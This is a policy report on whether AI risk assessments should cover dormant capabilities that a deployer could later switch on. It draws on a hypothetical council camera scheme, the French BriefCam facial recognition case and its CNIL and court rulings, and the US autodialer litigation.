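# Should AI risk assessments cover dormant capabilities that a deployer could switch on later?

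## What dormant capabilities are and what risk assessments cover

An AI risk assessment is a structured examination of the harm an AI system might cause. The organisation responsible usually carries it out before deployment and starts from the system's stated purpose. Many AI systems can do more than that purpose requires. A *dormant capability* is anything outside a deployed system's approved use that the system could do, or that someone could readily make it do.

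In a hypothetical case, a town council buys forty AI cameras to count cars, buses and bicycles at its junctions. The supplier sells the same software package to all its customers, so the copy on the council's server can also match faces, read number plates and flag "aggressive behaviour". The council didn't ask for these functions, and they are switched off. The package also includes a general-purpose AI model, which can handle many kinds of task. Staff can use it to query the footage, but so far they have used it only to write a weekly traffic summary.

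In this example, the company is the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system or places it on the market. The council is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Counting traffic is the *declared use*, the purpose the provider presented the system for and the council approved it for. An *assessor* is anyone who carries out or reviews the risk assessment, whether or not they work for either organisation.

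### How a dormant capability becomes usable

*Activation* is the step that makes a dormant capability usable. It can take several forms, which differ in what is missing and who has to supply it.

| Activation | In the council's case | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| A setting | An administrator ticks the box for number-plate reading | One member of staff |
| A licence | The council pays for the face-matching module and receives a key | The council and the provider |
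| An update | A new version of the software puts behaviour flagging in the standard menu | The provider, sometimes alone |
| A connection to new data | The police share a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they are looking for | The council and the police |
| Further work on a general-purpose model | Staff write a new prompt, or a contractor trains the model on more footage, so that it describes individual people | Anyone with access, or a contractor |

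Number-plate reading and face matching are *switched-off functions* here, meaning finished features already on the server that a setting, permission or licence keeps off. The general-purpose model has *latent abilities*, which appear only with suitable prompting, tools or further training. The provider may not have planned these abilities, and no menu lists them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "dormant capabilities" more narrowly, for harmful abilities that auditors can search for by training a model further.

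One capability may need several activation steps. With a licence but no watchlist, the council's software could tell that the same face had passed two junctions but could not identify the person. The steps also leave different records. A licence produces an invoice and a data connection normally requires an agreement between two bodies, but a changed setting may leave only a line in a log, so the cheapest step can also be the hardest for an assessor to notice.

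### Capability, use and risk

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, under which a machine-learning system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". For the cameras, "trying" means that somebody runs the function. If the face matcher would reliably find the right person once it was running, the cameras have that capability today, even while the matcher is switched off.

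A use is what people do with the system, including why and where they use it and on whom. Establishing a use takes different evidence. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (2026), a case study of motion-capture software, proposes audits that combine a review of a system's design with field observation of the people who operate it. Such an audit has to start from one chosen application, because auditors cannot evaluate every set of outputs a system can produce.

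Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, as the EU's AI Act defines it. The same capability carries different risks in different uses. Matching the faces of six employees at a server room door is much less risky than matching the faces of everyone who walks to a demonstration.

For a system with dormant capabilities, a rough formula separates the parts of the total:

R = R₀ + p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

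R₀ is the expected harm from the declared use. Each p is the probability that the deployer will activate a particular dormant capability while the system is in service, and each h is the expected harm if that happens. Suppose an assessor scores the council's traffic counting at 2 on some scale of harm and face matching at 60. If the chance of activation is one in ten, face matching adds 6 to the total, three times the figure for the declared use. If the chance is one in a hundred, it adds 0.6 and hardly matters. (The numbers are invented, and the formula ignores the fact that two activated functions may do more harm together than apart.)

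Much of the disagreement about dormant capabilities concerns the terms after R₀. An assessor has to know that a capability exists before giving it a term, and needs some idea of how often deployers activate such capabilities to estimate p. Leaving these terms out of the first assessment is much easier to defend if someone reliably reassesses the risk when a deployer activates the capability, before it can cause harm.

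A capability can cause harm before anyone activates it, but the formula treats it as harmless until then. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, describes how the United Nations World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with the American data-analytics company Palantir to streamline its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and would retaliate, although according to the World Food Programme, Palantir had no access to the personal data. Kornweitz reports no actual reprisal, so the case is evidence only of the harm that comes from what people believe a system might do. Similarly, residents who learn that the council's traffic cameras could recognise them might avoid a junction on the day of a protest.

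### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

"What the system can do" may mean what it can do now or what it could do under better conditions. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) provides terms for this distinction. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues wrote it at Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI models. The paper starts with *available affordances*, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has in its surroundings, such as internet access. It then defines three sets of capabilities.

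A system's *absolute capabilities* are all the behaviours it could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat, even though nobody has loaded it onto a running computer. Face matching, plate reading and behaviour flagging are absolute capabilities of the system on the council's server, because the finished code is there and needs only permission to run.

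*Contextual capabilities* are the behaviours a system could exhibit with its current affordances. A model that has the skills to browse the web but no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing. The cameras are contextually capable of counting traffic. They may also be contextually capable of describing a woman in a red coat and the direction she walked, since the general-purpose model is already running and a member of staff would only need to type the question. That ability is dormant in the sense that the approved use does not involve it, though no technical barrier prevents it.

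A system's *reachable capabilities* are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could eventually make available to itself. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers on its own but can do so by browsing to an online calculator. The cameras' reachable capabilities barely exceed their contextual ones, because traffic software does not order licences or request watchlists from the police.

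The council can do both, so for systems of this kind it is more useful to consider everything the deployer can obtain. From here on, this report uses "reachable capability" more broadly, to mean what a system could do with every setting, tool, data source and update that its deployer could realistically get. This includes anything the system could obtain on its own, which matters more for AI agents that browse, write code and spend money.

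In this vocabulary, some activations change the system itself, while others change only its circumstances. A setting or a licence key makes an existing absolute capability available without adding any. Further training can add new ones, and it need not be extensive. Sharkey and colleagues cite a method that drastically improved a language model's performance using between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the computation of its original training. They also count the databases that a system consults as part of the system. On that view, adding a police watchlist, which the face matcher consults in much the same way, would make the cameras a different system from the one the council bought, and even a perfect assessment of the original installation would not cover it.

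Sharkey and colleagues conclude that proposals to change a system's affordances should undergo an audit, as should changes to its databases. Such a rule is a *reassessment trigger*, a requirement to produce a new or updated assessment when a stated change occurs. They were writing about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and expressly set aside smaller-scale harms and narrower systems, so applying their argument to street cameras extends it. The definitions carry over easily, but a council might not be able to afford an audit for every changed setting.

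### Four kinds of assessment

Governments and companies already require several assessments that might catch a dormant capability. The four most relevant cover different things.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a *data protection impact assessment* when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data must carry out the assessment before the processing starts. The regulation names large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places as one such case. The assessment covers the processing that the organisation envisages and its purposes. The council would therefore describe the footage of junctions, how long it keeps the footage and who may see it. It would include face matching only if it envisaged using it.

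A *fundamental rights impact assessment* covers more than data. According to the law firm Freshfields, it also takes in freedom of expression, access to justice and the right to good administration. *Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires one from deployers that are public bodies or provide public services, and from certain others, such as banks that score people's credit. They must carry it out before they deploy a system that the Act classes as high-risk. They assess their own use of the system "in line with its intended purpose", where "intended purpose" is the Act's term for the use the provider declares.

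The council might never have to write a rights assessment. Annex III of the Act lists remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, as a high-risk use. It probably does not cover counting vehicles, and Article 27 would exempt the cameras anyway if they served as a safety component in managing road traffic. Face matching, the function most likely to affect residents' rights, would trigger the duty only once it became part of the system's purpose. The rules for Annex III systems also do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. When lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, they kept the rights assessment and allowed deployers to cross-refer to their data protection assessment. The digital rights network EDRi says in its *AI Omnibus analysis*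 (2026) that it will watch whether this becomes a shortcut that narrows the rights assessment to data protection.

Some US cities, including Seattle and Oakland, require a *surveillance impact report*. The department that wants a surveillance technology writes the report before the city acquires or uses it, and elected councillors vote on the proposal. The report covers the technology and its proposed use. Its scope is a little broader than that of the European assessments, because the department has to explain how the product works, and in Oakland has to include the manufacturer's own description, which may put a switched-off function on the public record. It is less certain that anyone then assesses the consequences of that function.

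A *capability evaluation* tests what a general-purpose model can do, largely apart from any particular use. The model's developer normally runs it, sometimes with outside evaluators, during training and before release. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed twelve developers' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that capability thresholds were a common feature. These are levels of ability in a given field at which a model would pose severe risk and its developer would need new safeguards. Since a model may not show its full ability when simply asked, evaluators rely on *elicitation*, a deliberate effort to bring out the most it can do.

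Of the four, only the capability evaluation focuses on dormant capabilities, and it covers few of those in the council's cameras. The evaluator tests a model, often months before anyone builds it into a product, and knows nothing about the town, the watchlist or the administrator's menu. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a similar criticism of regulation that targets models, because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. Outside evaluators may also see too little of what the developer knows. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best third-party assessments of AI lack features standard in more established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information by independent auditors.

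EU law makes the same distinction. According to the European Parliament's research service, the AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The council's package contains both a system and a general-purpose model. Its developer might have tested the model for dangerous abilities in chemistry or hacking, and the council might have assessed how the system counts cars, without either examining what the software could do with the faces of people at a junction.

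### Function creep

Critics of surveillance have an older term, *function creep*, for what may happen next. Loosely, it means the expansion of a system beyond its original purpose. Hundreds of publications a year used the term, but in *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) found that nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops, a scholar of law and technology at Tilburg University, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a system that processes data is supposed to do.

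A change can happen "imperceptibly" and still be "transformative" if each step is small. Suppose the council turns on plate reading to count each car once instead of at every junction. It then keeps the plates for a month to study commuting patterns. A detective asks about one car after a burglary, and a year later the police have a standing login. Everyone involved sees the steps, but each looks like slightly more of what went before. At some point, a system that measured traffic has become a different kind of system, one that records where particular people go. Koops describes this as change that looks linear but is not.

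People may see the change itself but miss its significance, which is the imperceptible part. Koops also uses this to distinguish function creep from ordinary innovation. In function creep, people have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change is transformative, so they have not had the discussion it required. This is also why the change is "contestable". Anyone who calls it function creep is accusing someone of skipping that discussion, and the person accused may answer that the new activity was always within the system's proper purpose.

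Other writers define creep differently. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) cites Koops in describing it as a gradual expansion that happens without an explicit decision. This is narrower than Koops's own definition, and the difference matters for anyone designing a reassessment trigger. A council that signs a purchase order for the face-matching licence has made an explicit decision, but the change can still be creep in Koops's sense if the order goes through the accounts department as a routine software upgrade. A rule that applies only when someone announces a new purpose will miss it. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* gives a legal definition, under which creep occurs when an authority redeploys data or tools for another purpose without clear legal authority or safeguards. That would exclude a lawful expansion with good safeguards,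 even if people had hardly discussed it.

Activation and function creep can happen together, but either can happen without the other. If the council held a public debate and commissioned a new assessment before switching on plate reading, that would be activation without function creep. Giving its ordinary traffic counts to the police to help them plan patrols might be function creep, even though no new capability was switched on.

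According to Kornweitz, Koops's remedy is for those responsible for a system to assess regularly how it functions and discuss possible creep. If creep occurs, they should argue openly that the change fits what the system is supposed to do, and make it more acceptable where necessary. Kornweitz thinks this concedes too much because it treats creep as an exception. Developers build face recognition and similar systems to be adaptable to new purposes, so on this view expansion is normal. If Kornweitz is right, the probabilities in the formula above are high and an assessor should expect activation. However, the essay supports the claim with a handful of cases, and adaptability alone does not show how often deployers use it. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of writing on the COVID-19 pandemic, found that its sources discussed creep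 largely speculatively, by pointing to earlier emergencies such as the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

### The question and three answers

The question is whether a pre-deployment risk assessment should cover a system's dormant capabilities as well as its declared use. One answer is that assessors should examine only the declared use, and any new use should wait for a new assessment. Another is that they should examine every reachable capability, meaning any that the deployer could realistically switch on or obtain. A third is that the provider or deployer should remove or lock whatever the declared use does not need, so there is less to assess.

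## Facial recognition that arrived in a software update: BriefCam in France

French police forces bought a program called BriefCam to search recorded video more quickly. The provider later added facial recognition in an update that the Ministry of the Interior had not requested, and investigators used it illegally in at least one case. What went wrong depends on which of the three answers is right. If assessors need to examine only the declared use, the ministry's mistake was missing a change that required a new assessment. If they should examine every reachable capability, someone should have asked from the start what later versions might do. If deployers should remove or lock what they do not need, the ministry was at fault as soon as officers could use facial recognition, whether or not anyone did.

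The case became public on 14 November 2023, when the French investigative outlet Disclose reported that the national police had used BriefCam illegally since 2015 and had actively used its facial recognition. The ministry then called in the inspectorates of the police, the civil administration and the gendarmerie, a military police force. Their report, *Usage de logiciels d’analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024), dated February 2024 and published that October, called facial recognition a "false problem". CNIL, France's data protection authority, questioned the ministry, visited two of its services and found in *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) that the ministry had broken the law in two ways over facial recognition.

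### What the police bought

BriefCam detects every moving object in a recording and records when it appears. It can then show, within a few minutes, objects that passed the camera hours apart. An investigator can filter them by type of vehicle, colour, clothing or direction of travel, and open the original footage at the moment an object appears. The police and gendarmerie bought only the version for recorded video and ran it on dedicated computers with no link to other databases. Other versions send live alerts or compile statistics.

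The forces needed such a tool. After Mohamed Merah's terrorist attacks in 2012, one investigator, with some help from the forensic service, spent a year and a half watching 10,000 hours of footage. The police turned to BriefCam after the attacks of 2015. The gendarmerie followed in 2017, after an eight-year-old girl disappeared and fifteen investigators spent a week watching video.

Duthe and colleagues found no overall plan behind the purchases. Staff in one département discovered the software at a trade fair, borrowed a copy and then bought it. Other buyers used the state's central purchasing catalogue, where legal checks were the buyer's responsibility. Nobody, locally or centrally, had assessed the software's legal position before buying it. The police spent about €700,000 on 32 licences, and the gendarmerie's first order cost €587,000. By February 2024, the two forces still had 57 working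 licences.

The ministry took eight years to settle that position. French law has a special category for software that helps investigators connect information from criminal cases. Police forces must declare such software to CNIL, and a magistrate must authorise its use in each case. Officers thought of BriefCam as a "super video recorder" and did not see that these rules might apply. The ministry's legal department left a general question about video analysis unanswered in 2017 and analysed BriefCam under a different law in 2019. Gendarmes later told CNIL that the department settled on the special category only in January 2023. In the meantime, officers never mentioned BriefCam in their case files, so a judge or defence lawyer reading a file could not tell that the police had used it and had no reason to ask what else it could do.

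### How the function arrived

Early versions of BriefCam searched for similar-looking objects by comparing pixels. According to Duthe and colleagues, they created no biometric template, the set of measurements that lets a computer match one face with another. Version 5.3 changed this in November 2018 by adding a function named "facial recognition", which the provider did not specifically tell users about. Officers could load up to 500 outside photographs and search the footage for the same faces. The software turned features such as the distance between the eyes and the width of the nose into a list of numbers and compared the lists. It also rated each image from one to three stars, based on how confidently it could extract those features.

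The function was on by default, and only the administrator of each copy could turn it off. Although the capability was dormant, an officer with an updated copy on a suitable computer could open it without any further key or permission. The provider alone had activated it, by sending out the update.

Only licences that the forces bought or renewed after November 2018 included facial recognition, and the forces updated their software irregularly. The inspectors counted 29 licences with the function, some of them on computers without the graphics card it needed.

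The inquiries give different dates for the arrival of facial recognition, partly because they describe different events. The provider released the function in November 2018. Staff at SCRC, the gendarmerie's central criminal intelligence service, told CNIL that it appeared there with an update in 2022, whereas the inspectors record that SCRC updated its licence in June 2023. To know what the ministry's software could do on a given day, an assessor would have needed the version number of every copy, and nobody was tracking the updates.

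The timing also limits what an assessment before deployment could have achieved. BriefCam had no facial recognition in 2015, so even a complete inventory of the installed software would not have revealed it. The assessor would have had to ask what the provider might add later. An inventory could have been enough for the few licences that the forces bought after the release, including three that the police acquired in 2021.

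### The one declared use

The inspectors learned of one investigation, after the riots of summer 2023, in which officers had used the function. They loaded photographs of suspected rioters, some taken from the national criminal records database. BriefCam found some of the faces in footage of public places, and the officers already knew these people's names from the database. Further inquiries ruled out their involvement, and the police arrested none of them. French law allows investigators to use facial recognition with the criminal records database, but no law allowed them to use it in BriefCam.

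Duthe and colleagues stress that humans, not the software, decided who was a suspect. This protected the people concerned from a wrongful accusation. However, the software had worked as designed, and as a result investigators used illegally processed biometric data to place uninvolved people on the street during a riot.

It is hard to establish whether this was the only use. By default the software erases its usage log after 365 days, and the log does not show which function an officer opened. The inspectors therefore relied on what the units told them, and wrote that they were certain of the units' good faith. Police units declared 177 uses of BriefCam from 2015 to 2023, and gendarmerie units declared 386 in 2022 and 2023 alone.

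The rate of one facial recognition use in 563 searches is misleadingly low, because the total includes searches on copies that lacked the function and police searches from before it existed. Counting by licence gives one declared activation among 29 copies, or about 3 per cent. For the ministry as a whole, the event with probability p in the earlier formula did happen. All these figures are minimums, since they depend on officers remembering and reporting what they did.

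SCRC staff said that someone had used the function once, during the riots, and that in practice it resembled a search for similar appearance, since it accepted even a photograph of someone's back. CNIL replied that an annex it received after its visit seemed to contradict this. The annex appeared to confirm that facial recognition had been used to look for a person in a video during a criminal investigation. CNIL linked this use to the summer episode but dates the annex to 10 January 2023, months before the riots.

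The date may be a slip for January 2024, since the inspectors were at work then and the annex was in a file labelled with one inspectorate's initials. If the date is right, the annex points to an earlier use that nobody declared. CNIL could not check this on the machine itself because the gendarmerie had uninstalled SCRC's equipment in March 2024, two months before the visit.

### Why the inspectors saw a false problem

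The inspectors gave several reasons for their view. The provider had added facial recognition after most of the purchases, without a request from any unit. Many copies did not have it. Officers seldom used BriefCam for anything, and seven of the 18 police services that had it reported using it once or never. Footage was often too poor for face matching, and people who commit serious crimes tend to cover their faces.

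These are good reasons to think that officers rarely used facial recognition, and they count against Disclose's claim of active use, but they offer much weaker protection against future use. Duthe and colleagues attributed the low use of BriefCam partly to poor internal publicity, a lack of training and irregular updates. A better-run ministry would have fixed all three problems, and more officers would have encountered the facial recognition function as a result. The inspectors also acknowledged that facial recognition would interest investigators if the law allowed it and the footage was good enough.

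The police and the gendarmerie handled the function differently. On 6 February 2023, nine months before Disclose's article, police headquarters emailed the units that had BriefCam, reminding them not to match faces with any such software. The gendarmerie sent no reminder, and it was gendarmes who described the summer use to CNIL. A single case cannot show that the police email worked, but the email does suggest that senior officials knew of the function before the riots. They banned its use in writing but left the function in place.

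The inspectors' first recommendation was a legal review before the forces buy any new digital tool. Such a review would have revealed much earlier that declarations to CNIL were missing, but it cannot catch a function added three years after purchase. The inspectors also proposed central monitoring of commercial products, which addresses the problem more directly, although the recommendation does not require anyone to review updates. They wanted investigators to resume using BriefCam, without facial recognition, until a state-built replacement was ready.

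### CNIL's second finding

CNIL first dealt with the missing impact assessments. The police sent one for BriefCam in January 2024, nearly nine years after they started using the software. The gendarmerie sent its own in October 2024, six years after it first used the software. The legal delay was shorter, because the duty to carry out these assessments in police work took effect only in June 2019, and CNIL generally allowed two years to comply. The ministry still missed that extended deadline by more than two years. CNIL also rejected any exception for trials, so a force must assess a program before testing it.

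According to the inspectors, the police's impact assessment refers to Disclose's article. The article, rather than the update five years earlier, seems to have prompted the assessment. However, the case is weak evidence against assessing only the declared use. Nobody had assessed even that use when the duty took effect, so the case doesn't show how well the approach works when a deployer follows it.

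CNIL found two breaches related to facial recognition, both of the same article of French data protection law. The article lets police process biometric data only when absolutely necessary and, in most cases, only when a law or regulation authorises it. One breach was the use of facial recognition in summer 2023. The other was the ministry's failure to take measures to stop officers from using a function that the software offered by default.

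The second breach did not depend on any misuse. CNIL observed that some of the ministry's services still had software with functions resembling biometric processing that officers could use, "at least in theory". It held the ministry responsible for leaving that possibility open. The ministry had not requested facial recognition or bought BriefCam for it, and police headquarters had forbidden its use in writing. CNIL cited the ban but still found that the ministry had not done enough. It wanted a technical barrier, such as a lock controlled by an administrator or, ideally, a version of the software without the function.

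The decision is therefore the clearest support in the French case for removing or locking dormant capabilities. Under it, a deployer can break the law because its staff are able to use a capability, even if none of them does. An assessor who recorded only that the police searched video for vehicles and clothing would have described the declared use correctly but missed the breach.

The decision is fairly narrow, though. The function was on, so CNIL did not have to say what a deployer must do when a function is off and locked. The function also involved biometric data, which the law bars police from processing without specific authority, so CNIL did not have to weigh how likely or harmful its use would be. The decision therefore does not establish that a council whose traffic software can also measure queue lengths must disable that function.

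CNIL reminded the ministry of its legal duties but did not fine it. It gave the ministry two months to supply the missing documents, block facial recognition in all software of this kind and prove that it had done so. CNIL would close the case by letter if the ministry complied; otherwise, CNIL's president could start sanction proceedings. The gendarmerie had already ordered its units to uninstall BriefCam, but other parts of the ministry had not. CNIL published the decision on 5 December 2024, before the two months had run out, so neither the decision nor the accompanying statement records whether the ministry complied.

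That statement, CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024), also covers checks on eight communes, the smallest units of French local government. CNIL found no use of facial recognition in any of them, but it ordered six to correct other breaches. Some uses of video analysis software were in principle illegal, such as automatically flagging suspected parking offences or gatherings of people. Communes could lawfully compile traffic statistics, but they did not always tell the public enough about it. An assessor who checked only for the use of facial recognition would have cleared all eight communes.

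### What the courts made of an inactive function

Within days of Disclose's article, the Ligue des droits de l'homme, a human rights group, went to court with several unions and lawyers' associations to stop local authorities from using BriefCam. They used an urgent procedure in which a judge has 48 hours to rule. The judge can intervene only if a public body is committing a serious and manifestly illegal breach of a fundamental freedom. The three courts that heard these cases in November 2023 therefore had to decide whether there was such a breach from the evidence the parties could gather in a few days.

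Tribunal administratif de Caen (2023) ruled first, on 22 November, against Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of communes in Normandy. The claimants said the group's software could identify people by their height, skin colour, hair, age, sex, clothing and way of moving, and could follow them automatically. The authority submitted no defence and sent nobody to the hearing, so this claim went undisputed, and the judge ruled on what the system made possible without examining which functions staff used. The judge ordered the authority to erase the personal data within five days, except for one copy that CNIL would hold under seal.

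Nice did defend itself, and won the next day. The city said that it had tried BriefCam at the 2016 European football championship and the 2019 carnival, no longer used it, and had never activated the facial recognition licence. It supported this with an email from its deputy head of information systems. The judge accepted this account in the Tribunal administratif de Nice's *Ordonnance du 23 novembre 2023* (2023), and added that merely holding such software would not prove a violation, since the city might use its other functions without making anyone identifiable. Yet Nice had tested another company's facial recognition at the 2019 carnival, so the unused BriefCam licence was poor evidence of whether the city would use the technology.

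The Lille court examined the question most fully, in a case against the nearby town of Roubaix, which had 470 cameras. The claimants argued for assessing reachable capabilities, saying the judge should consider everything the software allowed the town to do, even if the town left some functions unused. Roubaix replied that it used BriefCam only to search recordings for number plates when investigators made a formal request, and had done so 23 times in the past year. A senior official certified that the town had never used it for facial recognition. CNIL had inspected the system in April 2023 and, according to the town, found no breach.

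The claimants answered that the town might still use the function later. Roubaix then produced a letter from Lumatech, the company that sold the software in France. Lumatech said that face detection was disabled, that only an administrator account could turn it on, and that the town had no such account and had never asked for the function. In the Tribunal administratif de Lille's *Ordonnance du 29 novembre 2023* (2023), the judge relied on the only use the town could actually make of the software, found that owning BriefCam did not amount to processing personal data, and rejected the claim.

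This test covers more than the declared use, because the judge wanted evidence that the town could not activate the function. It does not cover all reachable capability, though. Roubaix could not activate the function alone, but it could have asked its supplier to do so, and nothing in the order suggests that the supplier would have refused.

The letter was also narrower than the judge's conclusion. It dealt with face detection, but the function at issue in the order identified people by height, skin colour, clothing and movement. One group of claimants had pointed out that, according to the user guide, those searches came with the general licence and did not need the optional licence for faces. A lock on facial recognition would therefore not necessarily have disabled them.

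La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group, argued in a court brief about the town of Moirans that BriefCam processes biometric data even without facial recognition. On its reading of the law, software uniquely identifies people if it can pick one person out of a crowd, even without naming them. The inspectors concluded that similarity searches do not process biometric data, because they compare pixels and create no templates. If La Quadrature du Net is right, some of the ordinary searches for which the police bought BriefCam already raised the same problem as the added facial recognition.

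The rulings for Nice and Roubaix are compatible with CNIL's later decision against the ministry. The ministry's copies offered facial recognition by default, while Nice had not activated its licence and Roubaix lacked the administrator account. The legal questions also differed, since the judges looked for a manifest breach and CNIL examined whether the ministry had met all its duties. The same product can carry very different risks from one deployer to the next, so an assessor's finding about one installation does not transfer to another.

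Cœur Côte Fleurie appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and also commissioned a technical examination of its installation, CNPP's *Rapport d'expertise technique*. *Intelligence artificielle et vidéosurveillance* (Conerardy and Estanol, 2024), an article from a law firm that acts for local authorities, reports the outcome of the appeal. The group of communes now said that it used BriefCam to search for number plates in investigations and to compile statistics on how people moved around, without viewing the images. It also said that carrying out the Caen order had damaged the software and left it unusable for weeks. On 21 December 2023 the Conseil d'État annulled the order because the case was not urgent, noting among other things that CNIL had announced its own checks. The court did not decide whether a public body may keep a facial recognition function that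 it does not use.

Conerardy and Estanol conclude that the claims failed for lack of evidence that anyone had used the biometric functions, and they expect that proof of activation would have led to a very different result. Such proof is hard for claimants to get because BriefCam's log, as the inspectors found, does not record which function an officer uses. Even a court with full access to the log might find no proof.

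The Conseil d'État has since taken a stricter view of video analysis itself. In *Nice*, a case about cameras at school entrances, it ruled that current French law does not authorise the city to analyse the images systematically with algorithms. That ruling concerned a function the city was openly using.

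## The case for assessing only the declared use

Supporters of assessing only the declared use argue that harm depends on how people use a system, and that a general system has too many possible uses to list. They also argue that an assessor who tries to cover every use learns little about any of them, and that assessors can reassess the system when its use changes.

### Harm depends on use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about an AI model without specifying a context. One of their examples is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a project deadline, with the malicious content on a linked page that the model is not shown. A developer therefore could not reliably stop a model from writing phishing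 emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

If harm depends this much on context, an assessor can learn little about a system's risk from a list of what it can do. The argument is weaker for a dormant function in a known installation, though. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse by people who hide their purposes from the model, and an assessor can get much of the context that the model lacks. An assessor of the council's traffic cameras, for example, knows which junctions the cameras cover and can ask the police whether they would like to search for faces there.

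Narayanan and Kapoor still want capabilities tested through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to misuse a model, to give early warning of what attackers can newly do so that others can prepare defences. They also accept that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful however they are used. In a reply titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) agrees with several of their points but objects to blanket statements, because some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment. The declared use is a poor guide to the risk of a capability that is harmful in nearly every use.

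### A general system has no complete list of uses

While EU lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, member states proposed applying many of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that someone might use in a high-risk way. Hacker, Engel and Mauer objected in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that a provider would have to analyse every possible application in every high-risk field. They feared that only the largest companies could afford to try. In a short version for Oxford Law Blogs (2023), they called it unrealistic to expect ChatGPT's developers to anticipate every risk to health, safety and fundamental rights in every conceivable high-risk scenario. They would place the duties on whoever uses the model for a specific high-risk purpose, such as scoring job applicants' résumés.

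The number of cases grows quickly even for a simple product. Suppose a camera package has five switched-off functions, and the council could connect it to three outside databases. Each of these eight additions can be on or off, which gives 2⁸ = 256 configurations. The assessor would also have to consider who will use each one and on whom. For a general-purpose model, the number of cases has no upper limit, since any new prompt may be a new use.

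The eight additions are few enough that a supplier could list them and an assessor could examine them one at a time, though examining them separately would miss some harms that arise only in combination. The argument that possible uses are endless is therefore weak for switched-off functions, even though it is strong for the latent abilities of a general-purpose model.

Even for a general-purpose model, an assessor can start from a serious harm rather than a list of uses, and work back from, say, damage to a power grid to the abilities that might cause it. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) provides a set of impact types and a severity scale that an assessor can use for this. It also advises developers to identify potential unintended uses and misuses. Barrett and colleagues wanted their guidance not to impose unreasonable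 costs, but that aim does not show what such assessments cost in practice.

In a statement to the German parliament, Hacker discussed minimum standards for all foundation models, the large models on which others build products, but proposed keeping risk assessment and management specific to each use. As a compromise, the final AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks, while most of its detailed duties for high-risk systems depend on the system's intended purpose.

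### The dispute over autodialers

US regulators and courts faced a similar problem with telephones. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts using an autodialer to call mobile phones without the recipient's consent, and lets recipients claim at least $500 per illegal call. It defines an autodialer as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce numbers using a random or sequential number generator, and to dial them. Businesses argued that a device's capacity was only what it could do as currently set up.

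In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that interprets the Act, decided that capacity also included a device's potential functions, because it was concerned that callers would otherwise evade the restrictions. The potential had to be more than theoretical, so a rotary-dial phone would not count merely because someone could imagine converting it. The FCC's reading was close to a test of reachable capability.

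On 16 March 2018, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected this reading in *ACA International v. FCC*. A smartphone owner can add autodialing functions by downloading an app, so the FCC's reading appeared to cover every smartphone. The judges gave the example of someone who invites ten people to a party by group message without first getting their consent, and who would owe at least $5,000 under that reading. Within weeks, according to The Regulatory Review's *Federal Appeals Court Calls Off Agency’s Robocall Ruling* (2018), a federal court in Nevada cited the decision in holding that a device on which a person clicks to dial each recipient was not an autodialer.

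An assessment rule that covers "whatever the deployer could obtain" could fail to distinguish a risky purchase from a harmless one. If the phrase includes anything available for download, every laptop in a town hall has face matching as a dormant capability.

However, an assessment rule that covers too much wastes staff time but does not make ordinary conduct illegal, whereas under the FCC's reading people risked paying damages for ordinary calls that made no use of autodialing. The judges noted that the Act might apply only to calls that use a device's autodialing functions. That reading would have removed much of the difficulty, but the businesses had not raised it and the court left the question open.

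The court also looked beyond what a device is currently doing and considered how much work would turn it into an autodialer, contrasting flipping a switch with rebuilding the equipment from top to bottom. By that measure, the capacity of the council's cameras would include number-plate reading that needs one ticked box, but might not include an ability that required months of further training. The ruling therefore better supports limiting reachable capability by how much work it takes to activate than ignoring everything outside the declared use.

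### Broad assessments can be shallow

An assessor who has twenty working days and looks only at traffic counting has time to check whether the cameras can see into bedrooms, how long the footage stays on the server and who has a login. If the assessor had to cover forty possible uses in the same time, each would get half a day.

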